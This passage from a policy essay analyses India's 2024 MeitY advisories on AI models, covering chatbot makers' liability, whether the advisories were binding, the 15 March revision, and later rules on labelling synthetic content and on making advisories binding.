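Because she paid, she can bring a claim under the Consumer Protection Act. A user of the free version would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The Act counts both her injury and the distress that came with it as harm. She also has to show that the chatbot's answer caused the injury. Kumar and colleagues expect this to be hard in AI cases generally, but it would be easier here than in most if she still has the conversation and took the pills that evening.

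The label might prevent the injury, if she reads it and asks a pharmacist. If she doesn't, the company could still cite it against a claim that the instructions for safe use were inadequate, which is one of the grounds for liability in the Act. A specific warning against relying on the chatbot for drug interactions would help the company much more than a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes. But a disclaimer may not be enough if the user suffered measurable harm and the company had no reasonable safeguards, according to Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays*.

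The popup adds proof that she saw a warning, but not that she agreed to bear the cost of any injury. It also has no effect on people who never used the chatbot. If the chatbot had instead told her that a named local doctor was a fraud, the doctor would not have consented to anything. Modi was in the same position in February, so users' consent could not have dealt with the kind of complaint that started the dispute.

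Permission helps the company very little in this case. The company could tell the court that the ministry had looked at the model, and a judge might give that some weight if officials had tested it on medical questions, but the letter did not commit them to any testing. Permission could even hurt the company. The requirement covered only "under-testing / unreliable" models, so the application might be a written admission that the company knew its model was unreliable, which the woman's lawyer could use as evidence.

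### The strongest version

Chandrasekhar still has a respectable argument without the insurance claim. It is sensible to test a model before hundreds of millions of people can use it, and calling a product experimental does not excuse the harm it does. Neither point depends on Rule 3(1)(b) or requires companies to get a ministry's permission. To justify requiring permission, he would have to show that companies won't test properly if the threat of later liability is the only pressure on them.

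The best evidence for requiring permission comes from gaps in the law. Users of free chatbots have no claim under the Consumer Protection Act, causation is hard to prove, and Kumar and colleagues find that the Act gives courts no good way to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell a model. Someone libelled by a chatbot has not consented to anything and may never find out. If liability after the fact is this weak, there is a real case for checking the largest systems before release. But Chandrasekhar could not easily make that case, because he was telling companies that existing law already held them to account, and effective law would leave less reason to require permission as well.

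This version would also justify a different scheme from the one in the letter, one that would need published standards and a tester with no stake in how a chatbot describes the prime minister. A supervised trial with paying or volunteer users and a duty to report problems would suit that scheme better than a yes or no from MeitY. The trial would also meet much of Matthan's objection, since real people would be using the model and the rest of the industry could learn from its failures. The size limit makes more sense under this version too, because an error in a very widely used system can reach more people.

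## Whether the advisory was binding, and what replaced it

Whether the companies that received the 1 March letter could ignore it depended on the legal status of advisories in India.

An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it wants from them. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, though they show how the government is thinking. A rule applies to a whole class of people or companies. The government makes it under a power delegated by parliament, which for the IT Rules is section 87 of the IT Act, and must lay it before parliament. An order directs someone to do a specific thing under a specific power. Section 69A, for example, lets the government order a company to block particular material on grounds such as public order, for reasons it must record in writing.

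The best argument that companies had to obey the advisory relies on section 79 of the IT Act, which makes safe harbour depend on following the guidelines that the central government prescribes. Although an advisory resembles a guideline, a letter does not qualify, because the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. The guidelines meant in section 79 are the IT Rules, whose full title includes the words "Intermediary Guidelines".

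### Advice or command

The ministry admitted that the advisory was not legally binding, TechCrunch reported, and Vaishnaw said it was not a "regulatory framework", according to The Wire. The letter itself only "requested" compliance.

Chandrasekhar took a firmer line. He told companies that the advisory was "signalling that this is the future of regulation", and added that the ministry was "doing it as an advisory today" and wanted them to comply. By saying "today", he conceded that the law did not yet require what he wanted, but he also suggested that a rule would follow, so companies might as well start now. The letter had the same tone, setting a 15-day deadline for a status report and warning of prosecution.

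The advisory was binding mainly where it repeated existing law. If Google had ignored it, and had made no reasonable effort to stop people using its services to spread unlawful deepfakes, it would have breached Rule 3(1)(b) and risked its safe harbour. That was already true in February, before the advisory was issued. The permission requirement was new. If Google had launched a new model without permission, or failed to submit a status report, MeitY could not have named a section of the Act or a rule that it had broken.

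The letter might still have mattered indirectly, because a court deciding whether a company had shown due diligence could consider the ministry's advice. The court would probably give more weight to the advice on warning labels, which are easy to add and plainly related to misinformation, than to the advice to seek permission, which no office existed to grant.

A large company also had practical reasons to comply, since it needs the ministry's goodwill on many other matters. The law firm JSA (2026) later described the force of MeitY's advisories as "reputational pressure". Such pressure is hard to fight in court because the government can answer that the advisory is not binding. Nachiappan thought the consequences of ignoring the first advisory were unclear, which probably worried company lawyers more than a small, definite fine would have.

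### The letter of 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later. The table compares the main clauses.

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | A label only |
| Consent popup | Suggested | Still suggested, or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Other laws in force as well |
| Bias and threats to elections | Systems must not permit them | Unchanged |
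| Deepfakes and other synthetic content | A label or identifier, with unclear wording about tracing the "first originator" | A label, plus metadata that can identify a user who makes changes |
| Status report | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Start | Immediately | Immediately |

Adding "other laws" to the clause on unlawful content changed less than it seems to, because Rule 3(1)(b) already covered any content that broke a law in force.

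Sources disagree about whether companies still had to trace who made or changed content. Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*, which quotes TechCrunch, reports that firms no longer had to find a way to identify the "originator" of a message. According to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, the new letter went further than the old one and required companies to identify both the first creator and anyone who later changed the material. The wording that the news agency PTI quoted, in Daily Excelsior's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models; calls for labelling content* (2024), fits neither account exactly. The label had to show that the intermediary's software had made or modified the item. If a user then made changes, the metadata (information stored inside the file) had to make it possible to identify "such user or computer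 resource". So if one person generated a fake video of a politician and another edited it, the file might identify the editor but not the person who made it. It is hard to see why MeitY would want that, so it may just be bad drafting.

The new letter cleared up two smaller ambiguities. In the text quoted by Deccan Herald (2024), "under-tested" replaced the first letter's "under-testing", which suggests that the term meant models that had been tested too little rather than models still being tested. The new letter also covered "further development on such models", so a startup that built a tutoring chatbot on another company's unreliable model would have had to label the chatbot too.

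The rest of the advisory stayed vague. JSA complained that the letter still gave no measure of "unreliable" and no acceptable form of label, and that it used a "consent popup" to inform people rather than to get their consent. MeitY again did not publish the text online. After 15 March Google could launch a model in India without asking anyone, but it was still supposed to follow the advice "with immediate effect", including the clause on bias, which no language model could satisfy.

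PTI and Deccan Herald reported the change without any explanation from Chandrasekhar or the ministry. JSA attributed it to ambiguities in the first letter. Those can't be the whole reason, since the ministry left most of them in place and removed the clause that founders and investors had attacked.

JSA nevertheless called the revision "a welcome change", and Nachiappan saw it as evidence of a nimble government that put agility ahead of regulation. The ministry did withdraw its demand quickly, after two weeks, but calling this agility is generous because it could have tested the demand on a few developers beforehand. The government had made a similar retreat in September 2015, when it published a draft encryption policy that would have made people keep readable copies of their encrypted messages for 90 days, and withdrew it within days after a public outcry. That policy was only a draft,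 whereas MeitY asked for compliance with the 2024 advisory before hearing objections.

### From advice to rules

The 15 March advisory outlasted Chandrasekhar's time at the ministry. Khaitan & Co's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms* (2024) describes another that MeitY sent intermediaries on 3 September 2024, about three months after he left, "in continuation" of those of December 2023 and March 2024. The IT Rules gave intermediaries 36 hours to remove illegal content after a court order or government notice. MeitY again used a letter to ask for more than the rule required, advising them to treat this as an upper limit and act sooner. It cited a case in which the Bombay High Court had ordered a social media platform to remove false material about the National Stock Exchange, including deepfakes of its chief executive, within 10 hours of a complaint.

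MeitY, however, moved away from the first advisory's permission requirement. Its India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 came from a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, the research centre that had called the 1 March advisory "timely". The guidelines list "innovation over restraint" among their principles. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now and rely on existing law and voluntary measures. They do not recommend that developers get approval before releasing a model. The guidelines are not binding either, so a later minister could still try to bring the requirement back.

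Chandrasekhar's forecast was much more accurate about labels. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information", with effect from 20 February, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026). Hairsine (2026) reports in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that platforms must label such content clearly and that nobody may remove or suppress the label. Singh (2026) adds in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that platforms must embed permanent metadata or a unique identifier where possible, and that they may lose safe harbour if they break the rules. The draft had specified a label covering 10 per cent of the visual area. The final version requires only a "prominent" label, which is easier to comply with but more open to dispute.

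The amendment also cut the 36-hour limit to three hours, or two hours for complaints about nudity, impersonation or intimate images shared without consent. It thus turned two of MeitY's earlier requests, for labels and faster removal, into binding requirements.

The new labels, though, serve a different purpose from the ones Chandrasekhar recommended as insurance. The amendment deals with where content came from. It covers audio, pictures and video that look real, and excludes routine edits made in good faith. The fallibility label in the 2024 letters warned that a model might be wrong, and it applied to text as well. Gemini's written answer about Modi, which started the dispute, would have needed that label under either letter if the model counted as unreliable. The 2026 amendment's definition doesn't cover written answers, so labelling them is still only advisory.

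### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to follow any advisory, clarification, guideline or similar instrument that the ministry issued in writing about their duties. Compliance would form part of due diligence under section 79, so a company that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) points out that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined legal consequence. MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", which understates the effect of making its advisories binding.

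Under the draft, each instrument must be in writing and specify the legal provision it rests on, the intermediaries it covers and what they must do. It must also be consistent with the Act and the rules, and concern the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of duties that the rules already contain.

Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) calls on MeitY to withdraw the proposal. Its main objection is that safe harbour should not depend on advisories, because the executive issues them without the parliamentary scrutiny and public consultation that laws and rules go through. It also notes that the draft does not clarify whether the ministry must publish them. Companies might then have to obey instructions that the public can't read, and would be likely to remove lawful material to be safe. The concern about publication has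 a precedent, since MeitY did not at first publish either of the 2024 letters.

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) in Delhi made the more technical argument that the draft is *ultra vires* (beyond the ministry's legal powers). It said the draft exceeds what section 87 lets the government do by rule and would let circulars have the force of rules without being laid before parliament. The Internet Freedom Foundation also objected that the instruments "are not anchored to the rule-making powers" of the Act, ThePrint reported.

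S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, replied that the government is "constrained by statutory provisions" and "will not exceed our authority", according to CIO Insider. The draft partly supports him, because an advisory that contradicted the Act would fail the draft's own conditions. JSA notes that a company could challenge an overreaching direction under Article 226 of the constitution, which lets people petition a High Court. But the company would have to obey or risk its safe harbour while the case went on, and most would presumably obey. Krishnan's assurance also doesn't address CCG's point about parliament, because a ministry can stay within its powers and still have too easy a way of making law.

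The draft would put less pressure on chatbot companies than on social networks. If a court decided that Gemini's output was Google's own, Google would have no safe harbour to lose by ignoring an advisory about it.

MeitY took comments until 14 April and promised to keep them confidential. On 22 August an official said the ministry might issue the rule on advisories separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry does not seem to have done so by early December, and it has kept issuing non-binding advisories. In the latest, which Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) covered on 2 December, it asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected.

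### The March 2024 documents under the draft rule

If Rule 3(4) had been in force in March 2024, the permission requirement would probably have failed its conditions. The letter was in writing and cited the IT Act and the IT Rules, but it did not name a provision that lets the government license AI models, because there isn't one. It was vague about whom it covered, because it did not define "platforms", and about what they had to do, because it named no office or procedure for seeking permission. Requiring permission is also hard to describe as implementing or interpreting a duty to make reasonable efforts against unlawful content. The ban on "any bias" has a similar problem. The clause telling companies to inform users about penalties would have passed easily, because the rules already contained most of it.

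Chandrasekhar's posts of 4 March would have done worse. They were in writing, but a minister's posts on X are not a ministry order, and his named no legal basis. He also wrote "significant platforms" instead of using the term in the IT Rules, which might have identified a class of intermediaries. So the startups that relied on his exemption would have had nothing to show a court. But the draft covers "clarifications", so MeitY could have put the exemption in a short formal letter that companies could rely on.

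MeitY could make a stronger case for mandatory approval by writing only to significant social media intermediaries, citing Rule 3(1)(b), and naming an office and a deadline. It could announce that it would not regard a company as making "reasonable efforts" if the company added a chatbot to its service without showing officials the test results and getting their approval. This letter would meet the conditions on writing, legal basis and scope, at least formally. The dispute would then be about whether requiring approval is a fair interpretation of "reasonable efforts" or a new duty. A court might well reject the requirement, but only after a company had put its safe harbour at risk by refusing to comply.

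That risk may change. In November 2026 officials said that the government was considering an end to blanket safe harbour for social media platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote content, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). The discussions were at an early stage, and the change would need an amendment to the IT Act. If it went through, the largest platforms would have less protection to lose, so the threat behind Rule 3(4) would be weaker for the companies Chandrasekhar had in mind. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reported that officials were also considering advance notice for major product changes. Notice is a lighter burden than permission because a company can go ahead without waiting for approval, but large platforms would again have to write to the government before a launch.
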